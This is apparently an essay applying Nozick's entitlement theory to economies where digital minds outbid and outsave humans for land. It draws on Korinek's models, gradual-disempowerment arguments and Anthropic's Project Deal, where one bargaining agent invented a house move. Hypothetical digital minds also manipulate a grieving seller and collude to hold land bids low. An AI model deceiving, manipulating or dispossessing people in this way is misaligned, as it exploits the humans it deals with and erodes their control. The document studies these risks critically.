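Korinek treats humans and machines in the same way. Both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labour. Each has a subsistence level, s_h for a human and s_m for a machine. A population grows if its members absorb more than this level, shrinks if they absorb less, and otherwise stays the same size. Production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or energy, which he calls T. In the simplest version there is one good, and total output is

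Y = T^a (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−a)

where L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and a is a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, a is also the fraction of output that T's owners receive as rent. The plus sign means that machine labour can replace human labour entirely. Because T never grows, each extra worker of either kind adds less to output than the one before.

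Suppose machines own none of T. They multiply until one more machine adds only just enough output to maintain itself, so each machine earns s_m. A human does A_h/A_m times as much work as a machine and earns that fraction of its pay:

human wage = (A_h / A_m) × s_m

If a machine does 10 times as much work as a person and costs $1,000 a year to maintain, the person earns $100 a year. If machines then become 10 times as productive at the same maintenance cost, the person earns $10 a year. The wage tends to zero as machine productivity, A_m, grows, whatever the value of a.

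Rent rises while wages fall. With a = 1/2, which is unrealistically high for land but simplifies the arithmetic, the same tenfold rise in machine productivity multiplies total output by ten, and therefore the rent on T too. Humans who own T get rich, while those who live on wages are ruined.

In the best case for humans, which Korinek calls the human maximum, humans receive their own wages and all the rent, while machines receive only their subsistence. Once machines add more to output than they consume, this economy supports more humans than one without machines. The human maximum can be read as humans owning everything, including the machines, or as machines being "emancipated but broke", which would describe digital minds that own themselves but no land. At the opposite extreme, machines own all the land (T) and humans have only their wages. Once the wage falls below human subsistence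 (s_h), the human population dwindles to zero. The economy continues without human customers because machines can produce for other machines.

For the general case, with many goods and any production technology, Korinek states that if machine productivity keeps growing, the product of an extra unit of human labour and the number of humans both tend to zero, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

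1. Humans remain at the human maximum. In practice, digital minds could work for pay, but humans would keep all the land, energy sources and other fixed resources. Under the entitlement theory, humans could achieve this only by choosing not to sell. It would protect human numbers through rent, but in the one-good version wages would still fall towards zero.
2. Digital minds have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into human goods. They might live in orbit, for example, on sunlight that would never have reached the earth. The condition fails if they want even one of these resources, such as farmland on which to put solar panels.
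3. Digital minds cannot do without some good that only human labour can produce. A taste for human music would not be enough, because they could live without it. If digital minds can do all human work, it is hard to see what the good could be.

Korinek's slides don't prove this result, and it seems to need an assumption about ownership. If humans kept even a tenth of T forever, they could always support as many people as that tenth can feed, so their numbers would not tend to zero. Humans could therefore fall below the human maximum and still survive, but they have to avoid losing almost all of the fixed resource.

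Humans could lose their property without any theft. Korinek (2018), in a second set of slides titled *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, notes that machines could accumulate resources under ordinary property rights if they were more productive or more patient than humans. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, give similar reasons why humans would be tempted to sell. Humans may be less patient, and a superintelligent buyer that can earn more from a piece of land can offer more for it than any human would.

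Korinek and Stiglitz also describe the likely order of events. At first, most of the scarce things that AIs want, such as silicon, hardly matter to human consumers, so humanity gains a great deal from trade overall, although some workers already lose income. As AIs multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people can't afford them. The human population could then decline without famine, if more and more people decided they couldn't afford to give children the space and education they would want for them. We can therefore infer little from the early gains, which would look like a boom, about whether humans will be able to afford land and energy later.

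### What later economists find

Economists have published a good deal on these questions since 2025. Much of the disagreement comes down to whether anything important stays fixed.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees with Korinek's model that wages in the long run approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. But in his model, output becomes linear in computing power and labour, so adding computers doesn't reduce what a human worker adds. Workers in the model suffer only a relative decline, because average wages stay above their level before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work, even as labour's share of income goes to zero.

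In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett supposes that land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land stays the same. Output then grows only about 500-fold, so wages halve. Technology that doubled productivity would restore them, and Barnett thinks innovation could offset the fall in wages for many years. It can't do so forever, because productivity growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100.

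The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that machines can replace human labour entirely. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) find that building up artificial labour reduces total human labour income if it is a close substitute for human labour and raises it otherwise. Near full automation, total labour income can shrink because fewer jobs remain for humans, even as average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Their production function contains capital, human labour and artificial labour but no land, so it can't show whether those workers could afford somewhere to live.

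Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, come closest to this scenario. They describe a "dual" economy in which autonomous AI respects human property rights, and humans and AI accumulate physical capital side by side. They expect the human share to vanish gradually, with AI capturing all the benefits of faster growth. They do not prove this, because they deliberately leave saving behaviour unspecified. In their framework, long-run growth depends on machines such as computers and robots, and people can build more of those. But they warn that the two economies may conflict over the planet's finite energy, land or minerals unless the AI economy moves into space.

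None of this work tests Korinek's result against data, which nobody could do at present. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* calls most economic modelling of the period after AGI irrelevant or actively misleading, because the models change a few parameters and leave the structure of society as it is. That may well be right about forecasts, but the models are more useful for showing which assumptions lead to poverty. The most important is that both groups want the same fixed resource.

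### Land in the 99-to-1 example

The 460-fold rise in human wealth does not keep up with the price of land if land always makes up 20 per cent of total wealth. At the start, total wealth is 100 units and all the land is worth 20, so the 99 units that humans own are worth about five times as much as all the land. After 153 years, total wealth is about 4.5 million units and the land is worth about 900,000. Humans now own about 45,000 units, enough to buy 5 per cent of the land. The price of land has risen about 45,000-fold, so the amount of land humans could buy has fallen to 1/99 of its initial level, as has their share of total wealth.

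Suppose a woman starts with $300,000 in investments, enough to buy three plots like the $100,000 one she rents and lives on. Her wealth grows at the average human rate and reaches about $138 million. By then the plot costs about $4.5 billion, so all her money would buy about a thirty-third of it.

Her neighbour owned an identical plot from the beginning and never sold it, and on paper he is now a multibillionaire. If all humans had kept their land and not borrowed against it, the human share could not have fallen to 1 per cent, because the land alone would be 20 per cent of all property. If the human share is 1 per cent, humans must have parted with at least 95 per cent of the land, and more if they own anything else.

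The result depends heavily on the assumption that land keeps a constant fraction of wealth. Korinek's production function supports this assumption, since the owners of T always receive the fraction a of output. If digital minds found ways to use very little land, its fraction of wealth could fall, but it would have to drop from 20 per cent to about 0.2 per cent for humans to be able to buy as much land as at the start. If land were hard to replace and rose to 60 per cent of wealth, all human wealth would buy less than 2 per cent of it.

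Scarce land could also slow the growth of digital minds' wealth. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that capital can wipe out labour's share only if returns stay high enough forever, however much capital accumulates, and this condition may fail if production needs land. Fast progress also makes last year's hardware obsolete, and investors have to earn back that loss. The example's assumption that digital wealth grows 10 per cent a year may therefore be unrealistic precisely when land is scarce. But as long as a gap remained between the two growth rates, slower growth would only delay the fall in humans' command over land.

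### Which goods decide the outcome

A human with 460 times as much money could buy far more software, films, medical advice and anything else that digital minds can produce in almost unlimited amounts, but that wouldn't guarantee they could afford food. Whether humans would be dispossessed or only decline in relative terms depends on whether they can still afford the goods that they need to live and that require a fixed resource digital minds also want. The clearest examples are food and living space, along with the energy and water they require.

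Korinek notes that the price of what machines consume falls faster than the price of what humans consume, because goods for humans take more human labour to produce. Scarce land would widen the gap, since humans need land for housing and crops and digital minds don't. Average inflation could therefore be low, or even negative, while rent and food became unaffordable.

Whether a 99-fold fall in command over a resource brings hardship also depends on how much of it people need. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that humanity uses only a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches the earth. A human who could afford a hundredth of an equal share of that sunlight would still have more energy than the average person uses today. People could give up far less farmland, because they already use so much of it. If cheap energy let them grow food in stacked indoor farms, a small share of the land might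 be enough too. Relative decline is more likely if digital minds can get most of their energy away from the earth's surface, and dispossession is more likely if they want the land that people use.

Even then, the landless would suffer first. Human landowners could grow fabulously rich from the same rents that drove human tenants out.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI seizing power, because these systems have served people well mainly while the systems depended on human workers, consumers and citizens. In relative disempowerment, humans remain wealthy in absolute terms but have less and less influence over the economy. They consider even that an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct resources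 towards its own ends.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that appears rich. Kulveit and colleagues first list the mechanism in Korinek's model, in which AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable while total output grows. Entertainment and pleasurable drugs might still be abundant. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that markets could stop maintaining the supply chains humans depend on once human customers account for too little of the economy, and could become too fast and complex for humans to take part in.

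The worry about supply chains seems weaker in the 99-to-1 example, where human spending is hundreds of times higher than at the start. Sellers don't usually abandon a growing market because another has grown faster. The worry would be serious if human spending fell in absolute terms, or if suppliers couldn't afford the land.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply, describes the economic argument as unconvincing. It argues that humans would lose their wages but keep their capital, which AI could invest for them. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the humans who owned capital. If AIs did earn wages, copying might push their pay down to subsistence, and human income from capital would still far exceed it. If AIs earned more than that, humans could tax those wages at over 50 per cent. The reply therefore predicts that a small group of humans would hold most economic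 power, and it suggests that this problem would develop slowly enough for people to deal with it as it emerged.

Only part of this reply works under the entitlement theory, which doesn't permit the tax. Low pay would make digital minds accumulate property more slowly, but it wouldn't stop those with some savings. According to the reply, only a small fraction of humans would own the capital, so everyone else could be dispossessed even if digital minds owned very little.

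Others doubt that even the rich humans would be safe. *Dos Capital* argues that the best returns would go to AIs instructed to seek them, so if AIs may own capital, they will end up controlling all of it. This assumes a lasting gap in returns, which humans with equally good AI advisers might close. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* objects that critics answer each part of the problem separately. They rely on the state to fix the economy, on culture to restrain the state, and on economic power to shape culture, although all three would depend less and less on humans at the same time. The entitlement theory makes this objection harder to answer because it rules out the state's main tool for correcting the economy.

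Korinek suggests that, in the long run, governments could respond to the scarcity of fixed resources by paying humans a subsistence income, steering technology in less harmful directions, or creating a human "reservation", in which humans hold restricted property rights over some of these resources. The income would have to keep pace with the prices of land and energy, so Korinek and Stiglitz would adjust it regularly. In the 99-to-1 example, a payment that grew 460-fold along with human wealth would still rent only about a ninety-ninth as much land as before.

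A reservation avoids that problem because people who own land can use it whatever its price. For energy, which people use up, Korinek and Stiglitz propose permanent rights to a continuing supply. But they think a reservation may work only if the law limits humans' ability to sell to AIs, because the offers would be so tempting. Under such a law, the man with the $4.5 billion plot could live on it as long as he liked, but he couldn't sell it to a digital mind.

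## Would the sales and contracts count as voluntary?

A man who sells a $4.5 billion plot because the offer is tempting sells it voluntarily by any ordinary standard. A harder case is a bookkeeper who rents her flat and owns a small, remote field that her father left her. Digital minds now keep books for almost nothing, so she no longer earns wages, while competition for land has pushed her rent up to $30,000 a year. The field earns her $3,000 a year. A digital mind offers $300,000 for it, enough to pay her rent for ten years. She would much rather keep the field, but then she would lose her home, so she sells. Under the entitlement theory, the buyer is entitled to the field only if the bookkeeper sold it voluntarily.

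### A choice between bad options

Nozick would say that the sales and contracts were voluntary. In his view, an action is voluntary if nature is what limits the person's alternatives. Somebody who would like to fly unaided but has to walk still walks voluntarily. If other people limit the alternatives, whether the action is voluntary depends on whether those people had a right to act as they did.

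He illustrates this with twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry, and who all rank the members of the other sex in the same order. The top-ranked woman and man marry each other, which removes everyone else's first choice. The second pair then marry, and so on down the list, until the last woman and the last man can only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. Nozick argues that they still marry voluntarily, because the other fifty people only exercised their right to choose their own spouses.

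He treats a worker who must work or starve in the same way. The worker is Z, and A to Y are the people whose choices left him with those two options. If A to Y each acted voluntarily and within their rights, Z's choice to work is voluntary. We check this by starting with A, whose choices shape B's options, and working down the alphabet.

The bookkeeper's sale passes this check. Her clients had a right to hire somebody cheaper, and her landlord had a right to raise the rent. Nozick thinks rent control rests on the idea that using or occupying a thing for a long time gives a person a claim to it, and he rejects that idea. None of these people owed her a say in their decisions either. Nozick argues, for example, that orchestra musicians who depended on the conductor Arturo Toscanini for their living had no right to vote on whether he retired. The buyer of the field only gave her one more option.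 Her sale was therefore voluntary, and selling the last thing she owned would be too.

Nozick counts forcibly shutting out competitors as an injustice, so if digital minds had used threats to drive human bookkeepers out of business, the sale of the field would no longer be clearly voluntary. But he gives no rule for cases in which only some of the actions that limited the seller's options were unjust. In an economy with billions of transactions, a fraud somewhere will have slightly worsened almost everyone's options. If any such wrong were enough to make a sale involuntary, hardly any sale would be voluntary, whether the seller was a human or a digital mind. Presumably the wrong has to worsen the seller's options significantly, but it is hard to say by how much.

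### Does this make freedom depend on rights?

Cohen objected that this account makes freedom depend on a prior theory of rights. Wysocki explains in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism* (2020) that this is a problem because Nozick uses voluntary exchange to justify the market. The Chamberlain argument is supposed to show that a distribution is just because people reached it freely. If "freely" means "without violating anyone's rights", the argument shows only that a distribution violates no rights if people reached it without violating any. Socialists could just as well define freedom as the ability to do whatever socialism permits and conclude that socialism never restricts freedom.

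The alternative is a neutral definition, on which you are unfree to do something if other people stop you or would stop you. On this definition, the market restricts freedom too. Wysocki quotes the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who points out that a landowner who keeps a rambler off his land restricts the rambler's freedom. So the rambler, and a worker without property who takes a dangerous job to avoid starving, are no different in this respect from Chamberlain when the state taxes him. Olsaretti's *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) had attacked the rights-based definition of voluntariness, arguing that it underlies libertarian defences of the unrestricted market.

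The objection affects whether the bookkeeper's sale was voluntary. If humans have a right to enough to live on, the people who left her without it did not act within their rights, and by Nozick's test her sale may not have been voluntary. Otherwise, it was voluntary. We can't use his test to decide whether humans have this right. Nozick believes that people have only rights against force, fraud and the like, plus any special rights they acquire, for example by contract.

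Libertarians can accept that rights come before liberty. Cato Unbound's *The Meanings of “Liberty”* (2007) argues that a political theory built on liberty must define it so that I don't infringe your liberty by stopping you from violating my rights. It adds that Nozick saw that this moves the dispute to which rights people have. The position isn't circular, because Nozick bases rights on the separateness of persons, not on freedom. But accepting it weakens the Chamberlain argument, which will no longer persuade someone who thinks the fans owned their money subject to other people's needs.

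The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski finds this reply unsatisfactory in *Against Moralized Freedom* (2013). In *Conceptual Claims Aren't Moral Claims*, he instead defines freedom as the absence of interference by others, and grants that property rights interfere with freedom in some ways while protecting it in others. Property law protected the bookkeeper's freedom when it kept the buyer from taking her field, but it also restricts her freedom by keeping her out of empty flats. On this view, a libertarian has to argue that the protection is worth the restriction, which seems harder in the case of people who no longer own anything.

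Wysocki also raises a problem about transfer itself. If I give a friend some land, he gains the right to keep me off it, and something must explain that change. If the explanation is another right, we can ask where that one came from, and so on without end. At some point the explanation has to be a plain fact, such as that I chose to give the land away. Olsaretti makes a similar point about somebody who takes your computer and pays £10 a week into your bank account. This is a rental if you agreed to it and a breach of your rights if you didn't, so we have to know what counts as agreeing before we can know whether anyone has violated a right.

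This seems right, and it exposes a gap in Nozick's account. His test covers who narrowed the bookkeeper's options, but not whether she understood the deal or whether the buyer bypassed her judgment. Those questions are especially important if buyers know far more than sellers.

### Force, fraud and silence

Nozick clearly rules out force and fraud. On a common rule that Wysocki discusses, a threat is coercive if carrying it out would violate the victim's rights. A digital mind that tells the bookkeeper to sell her field or it will burn down her barn is coercing her. If it supplies her electricity and tells her to sell or it won't renew the contract, it isn't, because it may choose its customers. (The Lockean proviso might restrict a buyer that controlled the only source of something vital.)

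*Trading on Ignorance* (Jeffers 2014) defines fraud as the deliberate misrepresentation of a fact in order to deprive someone of a valuable possession. By this definition, a buyer commits fraud by telling the owner that a field is contaminated when the buyer knows it is clean, but not by keeping quiet about a way to earn ten times as much from it.

A digital mind that commits fraud could also lose its right to buy. Nozick tentatively suggests that people have a right to trade only with those who have a right to trade with them, and that people can forfeit such rights through wrongdoing. On this view, a court could bar a fraudulent digital mind from buying land without violating the rights of humans who still wanted to sell to it.

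The difficult cases involve buyers who say nothing false. Jeffers imagines a village of 100 people who live on berries from 1,000 trees. Each tree grows 10 berries a night, and each villager picks 100 a day. One evening John offers a neighbour one berry if she promises never again to pick from a certain 100 trees. She works out that she can still pick 100 berries a day from the other 900 trees if nobody else changes what they do, so she accepts. She doesn't know that John has made everybody the same offer. They all accept, and the whole village now shares the 9,000 berries from the other trees, which gives each person 90 a day, 10 per cent less than before. John also gets the 1,000 berries from the trees that only he may pick, so he eats 1,090 a day.

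John used no force, told no lies, and delivered every berry he had promised. Jeffers cites the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who holds that a seller has no duty to disclose facts that don't concern the substance of the rights changing hands. Nozick seems to agree that the law should not intervene. He asks whether a buyer must reveal his plans for a purchase if the seller would refuse on learning them, but leaves the question to moral philosophy because he thinks political philosophy is concerned mainly with physical aggression. On this view, John still owns the trees, though he may have treated his neighbours badly.

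A digital mind could buy land in much the same way. Suppose 1,000 families own identical plots around a town, each worth $100,000. On the same day, the digital mind offers 900 of them $110,000 each, using a different agent for each family. They all accept, planning to buy a similar plot from a neighbour and keep the difference. When they try, only 100 plots are left, and each now costs $1 million.

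Nozick objects to a similar case, in which someone makes secret bids to all the owners of a substance, but he relies on the proviso because the buyer ends up with the whole supply. Jeffers replies that John's contract seems wrong for the same reason as the secret bids, even though 90 berries may be plenty to live on. In both cases, the buyer exploits the sellers' ignorance to their disadvantage. This isn't conclusive, because similar cases can be wrong for different reasons. Jeffers has a better argument from Nozick's own premises. Side constraints forbid using people without their consent, and consent means little when people have no way of knowing what they are agreeing to.

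### How much must the buyer reveal?

Cohen proposed that a transaction preserves justice only if everyone involved would still have agreed to it had they known how it would turn out. This standard would invalidate many land sales, because anyone who sold a plot for $100,000 and later saw it sell for $1 million could say that they would have refused. As Jeffers objects, it would also make ordinary insurance, investments and new businesses unjust whenever they turned out badly, and nobody could tell at the time whether a deal was just.

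As a starting point, Jeffers suggests a narrower rule, under which a trade is illegitimate if one party needs the other to be unaware that their own expected payoff is negative. John's contract and the purchase of the 900 plots fail this test. Surgery and insurance pass it, since the patient or customer understands the risk.

According to Jeffers, buying a Van Gogh from somebody who doesn't know what it is would also be legitimate, because the seller gets more than the painting was worth to her. That conclusion depends on comparing the sale with keeping the painting. If we compare it with a sale in which she knew the truth, she may have lost millions. On Jeffers's comparison, a digital mind with a clever use for the bookkeeper's field could legitimately keep its idea to itself and pay slightly more than the field is worth to her. His rule would let digital minds keep the same advantage that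 manufacturers had over landlords.

The rule might do more to restrict betting. In the earlier example of traders who bet on two events, the humans lose on average without knowing it, which seems to be the kind of trade Jeffers wants to forbid. But he also wants to permit ordinary investment, and it is unclear how to distinguish it from such bets.

Any rule of this kind creates a duty to disclose information, which conflicts with libertarians' usual principle that force is permissible only against those who use it first. Jeffers accepts this conflict and suggests disclosure laws and agencies to enforce them. These agencies would have to establish what a buyer knew and what it relied on the seller not knowing, which could be very hard if no human can follow the buyer's reasoning.

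### Manipulation and skill

Nozick doesn't list manipulation among the unjust ways to obtain property. Suppose a digital mind has learned from studying the bookkeeper that she makes hasty decisions when she is lonely. It waits for the anniversary of her father's death, sends a warm message in a voice like his, and makes its offer. Everything in the message is true. If only fraud and force invalidate a sale, this sale is valid. But the objection to John's contract also applies here. The method works only if she doesn't notice it, so she can't have consented to it. Someone who accepts Jeffers's argument about ignorance should probably exclude this kind of manipulation too, though it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary salesmanship.

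Superior bargaining skill is different, because the seller can understand everything about the deal and still do badly. Suppose the bookkeeper would accept anything over $250,000 and the buyer would pay up to $400,000. Any price in between leaves both better off. A skilled buyer might get the field for $251,000, which would give it a gain of $149,000 and the bookkeeper a gain of $1,000. The entitlement theory has no rule for how two parties must divide the gains from a trade. Even Jeffers's rule would allow this sale, since the bookkeeper still gains.

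If humans regularly get less than a seller as skilled as the buyer would have got, each sale reduces their share of wealth a little. The size of the loss depends on the gap in skill.

### When better AI models bargain with weaker ones

The AI company Anthropic measured such a gap on a small scale in *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees let its AI model, Claude, trade their belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Separate Claude agents then haggled in the office chat system without consulting the owners. The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, everybody had Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, instead. People exchanged the actual goods after only one of the all-Opus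 runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The better model got better prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the price of a typical item could differ by about 25% depending on which side had the better model. In one case, the same person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

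The people who lost out mostly didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of every run, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone who gets a snowboard they like may not care much about three dollars. The survey could also have missed a modest preference because it included so few people.

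Hadfield and Koh (2025) report in *An Economy of AI Agents* that Zhu and colleagues also found "large disparities" in how good a deal different AI agents could get. Anthropic describes its own findings as similar.

If the agents told the truth about the goods, every deal in the Anthropic market was legitimate under the entitlement theory, because the owners had authorised their agents to trade and nobody is entitled to a good price. Honesty isn't guaranteed, since one agent invented a recent house move while arranging a day out with somebody's dog. But even if agents are honest, a persistent gap in skill could move property from one group to another through legitimate sales, and the losers might never complain.

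However, these agents were acting for people. When Opus outbargained Haiku, the money went from one employee to another, whereas a digital mind that owned property would keep the money. No human did the haggling either, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do on their own. Someone selling a field would also probably get several offers and take more care than someone selling a bag of ping-pong balls.

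Humans could also hire good agents to bargain for them. Hadfield and Koh mention the economist Thomas Schelling's point that people can do better when someone with different incentives bargains for them, usually someone less desperate for a deal. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, need not fear eviction. But if everyone chooses a stubborn agent, the agents may fail to make deals that would have benefited both sides.

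Good agents would help less if the buyers stopped competing with one another. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations. Digital minds might similarly learn to keep their bids for land low. The entitlement theory would seem to permit this, because they would have used neither force nor fraud.

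### If only informed sales count

If courts cancelled every sale in which the buyer had lied, manipulated the seller or relied on the seller's ignorance of a loss, they would stop the secret purchase of the 900 plots and many lopsided bets, but digital minds could still save more, live on less or make copies of themselves. In Mitra and Sorger's model, the most patient household ends up with all the capital even though everybody foresees all future prices correctly.

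If strict rules about information and manipulation cut the digital minds' growth rate by 2 percentage points in the 99-to-1 example, the two groups would own equal shares after about 115 years instead of 77. The 2-point figure is a guess and may be too high. Most of the scenario would therefore still hold, but the rules would matter much more if digital minds got most of their wealth by outwitting people.

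They wouldn't help the bookkeeper, who knew exactly what she was selling and why. Olsaretti later developed a different account of voluntariness, on which a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. By that standard, the bookkeeper did not sell voluntarily, but the man with the $4.5 billion plot could. Cancelling her sale would make her worse off, because she would have to return the $300,000 and would then lose her flat. She needs an acceptable alternative, and under the entitlement theory nobody owes her one unless the proviso requires it. Olsaretti's standard would also count most early sales as voluntary, since many of the sellers would be comfortable and getting richer. It would mainly affect people who had to sell the little they had left.

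## Does the rule against leaving others worse off limit what digital minds may buy?

Ten years after selling her field, the bookkeeper has spent the $300,000 on rent. She has no wage, owns nothing and has to leave her flat. Nobody robbed her or lied to her. Any claim she has under the entitlement theory against the people and digital minds who own the land around her comes from the Lockean proviso. The proviso does cover purchases, and she is probably owed something under it. How much depends mostly on the baseline for judging whether she is worse off, and Nozick never settled that baseline.

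### Enough and as good

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick doubts that working on a thing makes it yours. He asks whether someone who pours their can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. He thinks the effect on other people is what matters, because they lose the freedom to use a thing once somebody owns it. Taking the last farmland could hurt many people in a way that taking a grain of sand from a beach would not.

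Read strictly, Locke's condition seems to rule out all permanent ownership of land. Suppose settlers claim plots one after another until Y takes the last plot and Z gets none. Y has left Z worse off, so Y's claim fails. But then X, who claimed a plot just before Y did, left Y unable to make a valid claim, so X's claim fails too. By the same reasoning, every earlier claim fails, including the first settler's.

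When someone claims land, Nozick says, another person, Z, loses the chance to claim land of his own and may also lose the use of land where he used to hunt or gather. Nozick adopts the weaker version of the rule against leaving others worse off, which counts only the loss of use. The owner's claim still stands if Z gets enough in return for that loss.

Cohen (1986) points out in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* that much depends on what people get in return. Where all the land is private, people without land have lost the free use of all of it, so the owners' titles are good only if something makes up for that loss. Nozick thinks private property makes up for it by putting resources in the hands of those who use them most productively, letting people try new ideas without persuading a committee, and giving unpopular workers a choice of employers. For most landless people, the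 main benefits have probably been wages and the things wages buy.

The proviso doesn't cover losses from competition. If I gather materials, make the same goods as you and take your customers, Nozick doesn't count your loss, so the bookkeeper can't complain that digital minds took her clients. But losing her wage matters indirectly, because the good living she earned had more than compensated her for having no common land to live on. She has now lost that compensation, even though nobody has fenced off anything new.

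### From water holes to land purchases

Nozick's examples are emergencies. Nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. If all the water holes in a desert but one dry up, the owner of the last one may not charge whatever he likes either, even though he didn't cause the drought. Nozick adds that the case would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to keep his hole from drying up. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a castaway back into the sea as a trespasser.

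The same limit applies to buying. If nobody may claim all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may claim some of it and buy the rest. Nozick says that every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso, a condition that passes with the property from each owner to the next. This fits Cohen's point in *Nozick on Appropriation* that buying and selling can only pass on titles, not create them. The bookkeeper's field carried the condition when she inherited it and still carried it when the digital mind bought it.

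Digital minds could violate the proviso together even if no single one of them owned everything. Nozick forbids owners to push others below the baseline whether they act "in coordination with others or independently of them". Suppose a valley has 1,000 farms, and over fifty years 100 digital minds buy ten each from willing sellers. None of them owns more than 1 per cent of the valley. If the new owners all fence their land and cover it with solar panels, and the local people have no other place to go, the owners have together left them with nowhere to live, which none of them could have done alone. In the case of a monopolist who buys up a substance, Nozick says that the original claim combined with all the later transfers and actions violates the proviso. By the same reasoning, each of the 1,000 sales could be innocent and the result could still violate it.

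But people can lack something vital without anyone violating the proviso. Nozick imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Patients who can't pay may die, but the researcher has deprived them of nothing, because the chemicals are still plentiful and the drug wouldn't otherwise exist. Digital minds could invent a cure for cancer, refuse to sell it to humans and still satisfy the proviso. They couldn't defend fencing off farmland on these grounds, because they didn't make the land.

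A digital mind that mined a distant asteroid would fall between these cases. Nozick discusses someone who finds a useful substance in an out-of-the-way place where nobody else would have looked. The finder harms nobody at first, but over time it becomes more likely that somebody else would have found the substance. Nozick suggests this might limit the finder's rights, for example by restricting what he may leave to his heirs. A restriction on inheritance wouldn't affect an owner that never dies, so a time limit, which Nozick proposes for patents, would work better.

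### Nozick's prediction

Nozick believed that free markets would not violate the proviso in practice. As someone buys up a scarce substance, the price of the rest rises, which makes it hard to acquire the whole supply. And private property makes societies so productive that people would fall below the baseline only in a catastrophe. Nozick later repeated that the proviso won't give reason for a more extensive state.

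Both reasons look weaker once digital minds do most of the work. Rising prices can stop a would-be monopolist, but they won't stop a large population of buyers whose wealth grows as fast as the price of land. And high productivity keeps the landless above the baseline only if some of the output reaches them, which may not happen once they have no wages.

Cohen observes that Nozick's defence of private property rests on an empirical premise, so facts can overturn it. Even if Nozick was right about every market economy he knew, he could be wrong about one where digital minds own most property. His own rule against leaving others worse off would then require owners to act differently.

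### Worse off than what?

Nozick says the baseline needs more investigation than he can give it. He suggests estimating how much of all income comes from land and raw materials in their natural state, rather than from human effort, to see how much room there is for different views. *The Lockean Proviso*, a 1982 paper that finds a serious conflict between the proviso and the rest of Nozick's theory, assumes that this estimate helps to fix the baseline, but notes that Nozick never says how. The choice of baseline may not matter much if the share is tiny, but it could matter a lot in the 99-to-1 example, where land always makes up 20 per cent of wealth.

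Josh Milburn, in *The demandingness of Nozick’s ‘Lockean’ proviso*, argues that Nozick means a world in which nobody has ever owned anything. That world needn't resemble the Stone Age, because people would still make progress, only extremely slowly. Milburn relies on several features of the text:

- Nozick discusses whether "a system" of property leaves the landless worse off, and then lists the benefits of private property in general. The list would serve no purpose if he were testing each holding separately.
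- He expects markets to satisfy the proviso, although a test of each holding would condemn almost all of them.
- His examples concern survival. He never mentions somebody who buys every emerald, which would leave others worse off than if emeralds were free for the taking but not worse off than in a world without property.

This reading is individual, not utilitarian. A gain for millions of people can't make up for one person who falls below the baseline.

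Other philosophers, including Richard Arneson and Peter Vallentyne, test each holding by comparing the actual world with one in which that particular thing stayed unowned. Milburn cites a counterexample from Joachim Wündisch, in which a woman tired of paying high prices for timber claims a forest and starts logging, which lowers the price that two established loggers can get. They would be better off if she hadn't claimed it, but it seems odd to say that she owes them compensation. Nozick excludes losses from competition anyway, so the example isn't decisive, and Milburn's textual evidence is stronger.

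Even if Milburn is right about what Nozick meant, Nozick may have chosen the wrong baseline. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, describes a guest who shoves cake into a child's face at her birthday party. The child is still glad she had the party, but this doesn't justify what the guest did, because the party could have gone ahead without him. Similarly, suppose a farmer fences off a field to grow peanuts, and her neighbour, who used to enjoy the field, is allergic to peanuts. The neighbour benefits from other people's farms, but that doesn't seem to justify this farmer's fence. The objection seems at least as strong against digital minds. If one of them sells the bookkeeper cheap medicine, that hardly gives another the right to shut her out of its land.

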